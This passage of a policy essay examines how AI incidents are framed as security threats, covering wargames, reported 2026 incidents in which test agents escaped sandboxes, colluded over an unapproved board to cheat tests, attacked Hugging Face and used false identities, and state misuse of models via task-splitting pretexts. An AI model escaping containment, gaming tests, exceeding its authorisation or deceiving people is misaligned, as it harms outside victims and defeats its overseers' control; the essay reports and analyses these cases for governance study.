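In the Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and non-state groups then race to acquire similar weapons. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

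The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against both accidents and attacks. They also proposed monitoring the spread of the technology and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a brief summary of the report, adds that containing the AI capabilities looked infeasible, so players preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures and partnerships with companies.

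Players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. If the government restricts models, it treats the capability as dangerous in anyone's hands, including those of domestic scientists and companies. If it pursues particular actors, it has to name them, and the case starts to look like ordinary counterterrorism or rivalry between states. Players also discussed thresholds for escalation and deterrence, even though the pandemic had begun by accident.

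RAND's published takeaways include no common position on China. The threat comes from many actors at once, which probably makes it harder to build a policy around one rival. Players had to deal with both the accident and the race, so the scenario can't show which did more to shape the response.

| | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise | Viral Uplift | Two Moonshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the crisis | Unknown at first, then uncontrolled AI agents | A Chinese AI breakthrough, then attacks of uncertain origin | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus, then a race to copy it | A Chinese AGI project, then an American firm's claim to have AGI |
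| First question to settle | Who did it, and was China involved? | How large is China's advantage, and who is attacking? | Does AI strengthen biological threats or transform them? | Are the claims about AGI true? |
| Preferred action | Depends on the culprit; protect infrastructure in any case | Sabotage, or use of access before it disappears | Surveillance and early warning | Help for American AI firms, with a dispute over how far to race |
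| Place for cooperation | With China against terrorists or rogue AI | With allies | With companies; no common position on China | An entente with China, for players who stress safety |

The order of the questions is an interpretation, since RAND does not time when each one came up.

### How far the results can be trusted

The four scenarios were run only 26 times in total, and RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency along the way, so the runs weren't exact repeats. The scenarios also differ in too many ways to compare feature by feature. Robot Insurgency has deaths in Los Angeles and a worldwide attack, while Cyber Surprise has a crisis in Taiwan and a Chinese technological lead. Any of these differences might explain why players in Robot Insurgency looked to Beijing for help and players in Cyber Surprise considered sabotage.

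The players also differed from a typical cabinet. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. In one group, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people recommended by other invitees and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Such people have probably thought about rogue AI before. A defence secretary who hasn't might want far more proof before accepting that software had attacked the country by itself.

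In the game, the briefing provides that proof. In a real crisis, somebody would have to persuade the president, other ministers and foreign governments, probably while China denied responsibility and some officials still suspected China. The exercises provide little evidence about this step, which is crucial in securitization theory. They also provide little evidence about whether China would cooperate, because every participant played an American official.

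A more basic problem is that a group playing the Principals Committee has already treated the incident as a national-security matter, and the Robot Insurgency scenario has the government considering military options from the start. These games therefore don't show that officials would bring an AI incident to the National Security Council or think of military options unprompted. The support for working with China is better evidence, because players arrived at it in a setting that made confrontation easy to imagine.

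Girven, a member of RAND's team, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and a handful of runs can be useful for that purpose. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, or about six per scenario. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

Numbers like that would be enough for a proper experiment. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes war games designed as laboratories, with enough plays to produce large datasets. RAND could borrow the approach by telling each group at random in the second turn that China, a terrorist group or an uncontrolled agent was responsible, while keeping the damage the same. Smith and colleagues suggest that future games might let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would be a smaller change.

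### Other players and other settings

Some exercises set outside the National Security Council give an idea of how the setting affects players' responses. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France to play Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints.

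These officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a more routine operational problem. That question hardly arises for an American group placed in a simulated emergency meeting. The European players also struggled to act against the developer, because that meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had promoted. They depended on that company's own assessment of the risks. The exercise suggests that being a domestic company can protect a model's developer, at least for a while, although there was no version with a foreign developer for comparison.

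The Europeans debated whether to share threat intelligence with only a few trusted states or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The Americans in Robot Insurgency faced much the same choice, although the European scenario involved no rogue agents or mass deaths.

The competitor argument about China can also come up in a crisis that has no attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about economic disruption, including jobs and taxes. Players from government, business and civil society worried that faster adoption of AI would destabilise the country and that slower adoption would give ground to China, and they found no easy answer.

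Other designers make China the culprit. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players across seven games struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and attribution came too slowly to be much use. A real government could mistakenly treat domestic objections to AI as a foreign operation. RAND's recommendations include worker retraining and credible safety commitments from AI firms, which would address the grievances no matter who was exploiting them.

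A named adversary can also change which problems players want to handle. The Republic of Agora (2025) carries a report on three cyber war games that were not specifically about AI. The players agreed that recovery at home had to come first, but in the China scenario they were eager to leave it to domestic agencies. They disagreed about whether the public needed to see sharp retaliation abroad. One player thought covert action would not reassure anyone: "A physical visual—that's how the American people are." The survey experiments suggest that this player overestimated public support for force when nobody has died.

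The clearest example of a game with a fixed culprit is an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members of Congress on 21 July 2026. The players came from two House committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the bipartisan group defended American ports, railways and logistics software during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side, and it shifted its attacks to whatever the members had left undefended.

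CSIS introduces the exercise by citing the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's models and a speech by Xi Jinping on China's role in AI as signs of a new age of cyber strategy. After the game, Representative Michael McCaul said it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the committees' release on EIN Presswire. The players had no opportunity to discover that an American company's system was responsible, or to ask whether China might help contain it.

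## AI agents that cause harm without human direction

In RAND's exercise, a facilitator had to tell the players that uncontrolled software had attacked them. In July 2026, a company reported a similar attack, on a far smaller scale, by software it had built. Nobody was known to have died and no foreign government was involved, so the case is close to the domestic-agent column of the hospital table. In that column, a safety regulator, liability law and a demand for testing seemed the easiest responses to argue for, but Washington responded rather differently over the next four months.

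### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company did not intend to release. They ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. Such tests take place in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

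According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began getting past the sandbox's controls on 8 July and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and they also attacked one other outside service. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the damage as limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

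When Hugging Face published its account of the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July that the agent was its own. For the five days before that, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not who operated it, and an official could have guessed that a foreign state was responsible.

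The best figures on scale come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been helping each other cheat on the test through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

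These figures cover only the week of 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers to look only at events in that period. Agents were already leaving each other messages in May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that staff traced to a cyber test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents began the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

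Accounts of the Hugging Face incident differ on who was to blame. OpenAI has said that the models acted without malicious intent, and a Hugging Face engineer likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Many newspapers wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" in remarks that Common Dreams collected. She argued that people were mistaking a badly specified reward for autonomy, when the company had set the task and given the system the access to do it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute took the opposite view, saying that "the AI itself was the attacker".

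The disagreement is partly about responsibility. If the software was the attacker, the incident looks like a new kind of threat, and officials will want threat specialists to handle it. If the company set a hacking task in an insecure sandbox, the incident looks like negligence, which a court or regulator could handle. Khlaaf is right that the agents were doing a version of their assignment, but nobody had assigned them Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI still failed to predict what its own system would do.

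### Other laboratories and a government tester

The July incident was one of many. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports two disclosed events at Anthropic and one escape from a test environment at each of Meta and Google. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's wider count of 44 incidents, which includes agents that escaped, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

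On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

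In one Anthropic case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

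In another case, the operator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In July it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so these results do not measure how often products on sale would take such actions.

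On the bare facts, software run by a foreign government tried to sabotage a public code project under false names. American officials did not treat it as a British operation, which would have been absurd, because the institute published the facts itself and Britain is an ally. If the same 19 actions had come from a state laboratory in Beijing, any difference in how they were seen would have come almost entirely from what people already believed about the operator, as it did when Jardine and colleagues had respondents compare China with the United Kingdom.

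### The American response, step by step

Part of the federal response was in place before the intrusion. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) assigned work on "secure frontier model deployment" to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order links this security work to maintaining American leadership in AI. CNAS complained in July that federal oversight did not cover models used only inside a company, such as the one mainly responsible for the intrusion.

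The early reactions focused on domestic measures. The think tank CNAS recommended alignment research, mandatory incident reporting, oversight of internal models and more money for the US government's AI testers, who had about $10 million a year compared with $88 million in Britain. Its analysis of the incident did not mention China, although six weeks earlier it had published a report calling Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat.

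On 3 August, the House subcommittee requested a briefing and fifteen state attorneys general issued their demand. Existing reporting laws had less effect. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

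In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

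President Trump played down the threat. Speaking by phone to a technology summit in mid-September, he said, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing a hoax, though he also said "we have to be careful". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the remark came amid growing calls to slow AI development.

On 29 September, Trump announced a White House accord with six AI companies. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would in effect police themselves. The same day, he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the new name does not refer to a new technical category. In official documents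 since then, "SI" has meant roughly what "AI" did.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the three vice chairs as Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering; FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are members.

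Anthropic's visa applications were the task force's first case. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 15 October the leaders held their first official meeting and adopted a charter, which sets a deadline of about mid-February 2027 for their report. They put Michael in charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules, although the charter reportedly includes the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government.

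The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body that writes technical standards, published guidance on such incidents jointly with the NSA and CISA. The task force met again in November. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published in The Standard, says that members discussed national standards for incident reports from developers and how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to lapse in early December.

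The Justice Department set up its own task force against the misuse of AI in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes the targets, which include "foreign state and state-sponsored actors", international criminal groups and people engaged in fraud. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that the department plans to press companies to keep safeguards over how their systems behave.

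The table codes these steps by the four measures of response used for the hospital example.

| Step in 2026 | Lead agency | Legal instrument | Party blamed | Action demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State letter, 3 August | State attorneys general | Demand to preserve data | OpenAI | Keep the evidence |
| Senate inquiry, September | A senator | Congressional investigation | OpenAI | An explanation |
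| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Consumer and competition regulator | Investigation of several firms | None yet | None announced |
| Accord, 29 September | White House | Voluntary pledge | Nobody | Self-policing |
| Task force, October | Director of National Intelligence, with Defense, FTC and personnel office | Executive charter, no new rules | Developers that report late or fail to act | Prompt notice and repair |
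| Guidance, 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary practices | Nobody | Containment and reporting |
| Justice Department memorandum, 13 October | Prosecutors and the FBI | Criminal and civil law | Foreign states, criminals, fraudsters | Prosecution |
| Task force meeting, November | Same task force | Options for legal protection | Nobody | Reports from developers and infrastructure firms |

A rival state appears in only one row, and there the subject is people who misuse AI.

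### What counts as a control incident

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), calls an incident of this kind an "SI control incident". It defines this as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and that compromise rules or security measures the operator used to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The rules can be implicit, so an incident can still qualify if the developer never told the agent to leave other companies alone. The incident need not affect an outsider. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

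An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, which security specialists call prompt injection, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. They do the same when someone has deliberately built a backdoor into a model. Either event could lead an agent to steal files, just as an uninstructed agent might, but the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident.

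The new category, control incidents, covers events in which an AI system is the source of the incident, whereas the ordinary legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine.

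The footnotes exclude incidents caused by adversaries without arguing for the exclusion at length. Eurasia Review gives a sensible reason for it: different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result looks much the same. After a prompt injection, investigators need to find the person who wrote the hidden commands, whereas a control incident involves no such person, so they need the developer's logs, training records and monitoring. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

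The definition of a control incident excludes hostile direction, so an official who uses the term has already decided that no foreign state gave the order. The term is useful for preventing false accusations after an accident. It is much less useful at the start of an incident, because someone has to rule out an adversary before applying it. In July, nobody seems to have been able to do so until the 20th, when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and informed Hugging Face.

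The security agencies also stay involved in incidents given this label. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any existing legal duties towards CISA, then voluntarily share details with two new centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. An intelligence agency therefore receives reports on events that, by definition, no enemy caused. Parnes (2026) argues in an opinion article of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

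### Security agencies in charge, with few exceptional powers

Security agencies can evidently take charge of an AI incident that involves no enemy. Until now, this was mostly a possibility raised in Ortega's proposal and RAND's games. The country's chief intelligence officer now leads federal policy on AI incidents, a defence official is designing the reporting system, and the NSA helped write the practices. None of them has blamed a rival for the Hugging Face intrusion or the visa applications.

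It is less clear how far this amounts to a national-security framing, because it has so far involved almost no exceptional powers. The accord and the guidance are voluntary, and the October meeting produced no rules. The task force's chair, Clayton, is an intelligence chief who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, and two of his three vice chairs come from civilian agencies. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, and that he pointed to the way financial regulators and banks worked out risk models together. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked whether the task force would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations.

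The incident also probably didn't cause the agencies' involvement, since the June order had already given the NSA and CISA a role. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the October guidance to a White House plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026, both before the intrusion. The break-in probably sped up this work and gave it a specific case to address. But the agencies were involved because officials already regarded advanced AI as a cybersecurity matter, and an agent that breaks into servers fits that view well. If an agent had instead given thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug, the same agencies might not have responded.

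This case fits poorly with the strict version of securitization theory, which depends on someone declaring a threat. Trump, the most authoritative speaker in the country, called this one a hoax, and within three weeks he had put his intelligence chief in charge of it. Balzacq's version fits better because it gives weight to standing institutions and tools. Trump gave a different reason for the task force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes the announcement, which said its job was to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

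### The argument that slowing down helps China

Leadership of that kind implies someone to lead, which is where the competitor argument about China comes in.

American officials were arguing long before July that the United States must not fall behind in AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order issued that December, set out to remove state laws that might hold companies back, so that the country "wins the AI race, as we must". After the intrusion, Clayton made a milder version of the argument. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that falling behind increases the risks from adversaries, known and unknown. On this view, developing AI quickly is safer than pausing. According to TechRadar, the administration's position is that slowing development would hand China the lead and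 might compromise national security.

Some investors heard the same argument from industry. Ricky Ho, who manages a fund in Singapore, noted that OpenAI's disclosure came days after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3. He said the conversation was shifting towards how the United States should preserve its lead, and he read OpenAI's proposal for a standard federal safety review in that light. He argued that one clear safety rule helps a company compete by replacing many uncertain ones. This is Ho's interpretation, not a statement by OpenAI.

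Several heads of AI laboratories called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". An Anthropic researcher had recently quit, warning that the AI arms race was unsafe. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, wanted to "end the race to replace humanity".

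Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

These people were not all answering the same question. Someone can accept that China would gain from a unilateral American pause and still favour slowing down if others do too, which is presumably why Amodei asked for cooperation between countries. The China argument is strongest against a pause by one company or country, and weak against better sandboxes, incident reports or a rule against restarting a test before finding out what went wrong, none of which has to take much time. CNAS also argued that racing gives companies a reason to neglect alignment research, which is slow. If OpenAI's models can't reliably stay inside their limits, getting more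 of them sooner is a doubtful advantage. Despite the rivalry, Washington agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing in late September.

Competition over control can involve allies as well as rivals. TechRadar reports that in September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until testing in the United States was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that his government had worked with the White House to keep its pre-release access to models. The article gives no reason for the request, which may only have concerned the order of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies outside the companies that have found and published incidents of this kind. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent cases only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies they breached.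 A delay for British testers would have weakened one of those sources to put American testing first.

### Why nobody named an enemy

The simplest explanation for why officials did not blame a foreign culprit is that everyone knew whose AI had done it. OpenAI said its own agents were responsible the day after it worked this out, and Anthropic reported its own model to the government. An official who wanted to blame China would have had to contradict the company's own admission. This explanation fits well, but because these developers all came forward or confirmed the facts, the record has no case for comparison in which an undirected agent did damage and its owner stayed unknown.

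According to TechRadar, an Israeli company called Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the incidents, but the American responses did not make an issue of this foreign connection. This suggests that a foreign connection isn't enough by itself for an incident to be treated as a national-security threat. The test is only partial because Israel is an ally, and it provides little evidence of how the US would have responded if the testers had been Chinese.

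The absence of deaths only partly explains how these incidents are treated. In the survey experiments, deaths made people favour harsher action, but GTG-1002 is not known to have killed anyone either, and Anthropic still attributed it to a Chinese state group. Deaths therefore don't seem necessary for naming a rival, though they may well be necessary for exceptional measures, and their absence probably helps to explain why nearly everything in the table is voluntary. The Viral Uplift players, whose scenario started with a pandemic, were soon discussing deterrence.

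The victim being a private company also cannot explain this. The visa applications went to the State Department, and an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June, but officials did not accuse a rival in either case. A public victim may still affect the tone of the response. The task force issued its sharpest warning after the State Department case, in which nothing broke, while the White House had answered the much more serious attack on Hugging Face with an accord. But the task force was new in October and may simply have wanted to be heard.

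Company lobbying could account for the mildness of the response. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Two of the task force's vice chairs come from the technology industry, Michael from Uber and Kupor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of this proves influence, but self-regulation is roughly what one would expect companies to ask for. Lobbying is a poor explanation, though, for the lack of a foreign enemy in the official response. A company in trouble over its own agents would benefit from talk of a Chinese threat, which would draw attention away from the company and supply a reason not to regulate it. If lobbying had shaped how officials described the incidents as well as what they proposed, one would expect them to have mentioned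 China more often when responding to these incidents, and not only when arguing against slowing down.

Voters may matter more than either side of that dispute. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) links the renaming of AI to the technology's poor public image, which voters made clear in the midterm elections. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 57 percent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23 percent said he had handled it well. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, before the task force's report is due. They can hold hearings on OpenAI's agents, and they can summon a domestic company much more easily than a foreign intelligence service.

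## Misuse by foreign states, as reported by AI developers

Foreign intelligence services misuse AI models, and the public usually learns about it from the company whose model they used, because outsiders generally can't see what the company's customers typed. The company also decides which cases to publish and how to label the people involved, so a few of its analysts can determine whether an incident is presented to the public as espionage or as ordinary crime.

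This kind of reporting began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had shut down accounts belonging to hacking groups tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The hackers had mostly wanted research, translation and help with code. A year later OpenAI described "Peer Review", an operation whose members probably came from China and had used ChatGPT while working on a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. Google and Anthropic began publishing similar reports in 2025. OpenAI has continued its own series. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers propaganda campaigns from Russia and Iran.

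The hackers in the 2026 reports rely on AI far more heavily than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, labelled GTG-20006, that used Anthropic's model Claude at every stage of its operations. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it evaded detection. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect particular guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026.

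### From an account to a state

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found using automated safeguards and its own investigators. Investigators start with individual accounts and then have to work out which ones belong together, where the users are and whom they work for. Whom the users work for is usually the hardest to establish, and it matters most for framing the misuse as a threat from a rival state.

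Language and working hours help to locate users. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users drafted emails for a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in the Simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland, not the Traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China. They also used VPNs, which hide a user's location. This is weak evidence of espionage, because OpenAI blocks its models in China and anyone there needs a workaround like this to use them.

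The best evidence of who users work for is often what they reveal in their prompts. One user in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) called his social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Other prompts contained terms from China's public security system. OpenAI inferred that the accounts were probably serving the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. It thought a separate group probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. Having such clients connects the company to the state, but doesn't show that anyone in Beijing ordered a particular post.

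Analysts can also compare a hacker's methods with those of a known group. Anthropic found its attribution of GTG-20006 consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The case against the Russian state therefore depends on both Anthropic's judgment about GTG-20006 and the US government's judgment about Midnight Blizzard.

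AI is making some of the older clues about who is behind an attack less useful. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a government, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable because individuals can run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. Hackers also steal customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a model and identify the customer to bill, so the developer sees the hacker's activity under an innocent customer's name. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month, accessing AI models only through stolen keys.

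Even when investigators know a lot about the people behind an operation, their connection to a state may remain unclear. Anthropic traced a long espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but did most of its hands-on hacking against victims inside China. Its members might have been contractors, freelancers or students building up a portfolio, and their nationality and interest in foreign governments aren't enough to show which.

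### What outsiders can check

Reports of propaganda are easier to check than reports of espionage because propaganda has to appear in public. In August 2026 OpenAI accused the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, of being a front for a campaign from Russia. Fortune (2026) searched an internet archive and found that the institute's site had existed since February 2025 but had published nothing until that October. One listed author hadn't known the site was using her name, and other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank.

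Fortune's checks are good evidence that the institute was misleading people, but the claim that Russians ran it still depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account records.

Those records can mislead the company too, since users may lie or boast in their prompts. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could falsely take credit for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' claims and did not identify who was ultimately behind them. If an operator exaggerates to impress a supervisor and the developer repeats the claims, the public may think a foreign campaign is more dangerous than it is.

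With a cyberattack, outsiders mostly need indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. A victim that finds a match has independent evidence that the attack happened, but it may still not know who carried it out.

Companies also see only the misuse of their own products. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. A state that relies entirely on such models may never appear in an American company's threat report.

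### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of state misuse is GTG-1002, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

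The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including when to move from scanning to breaking in and the final choice of what to steal.

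Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in tactical operations, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. In its two worked examples, Claude spent between one and six hours on a task and a human operator spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing it. By time alone, people would account for about 1 to 14 percent of the work, somewhat less than the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic attributes to them, so the estimate must include something besides time. More importantly, time does not measure influence on the outcome, which may depend more on the ten minutes a person spends choosing a target than on the four hours a program spends attacking it.

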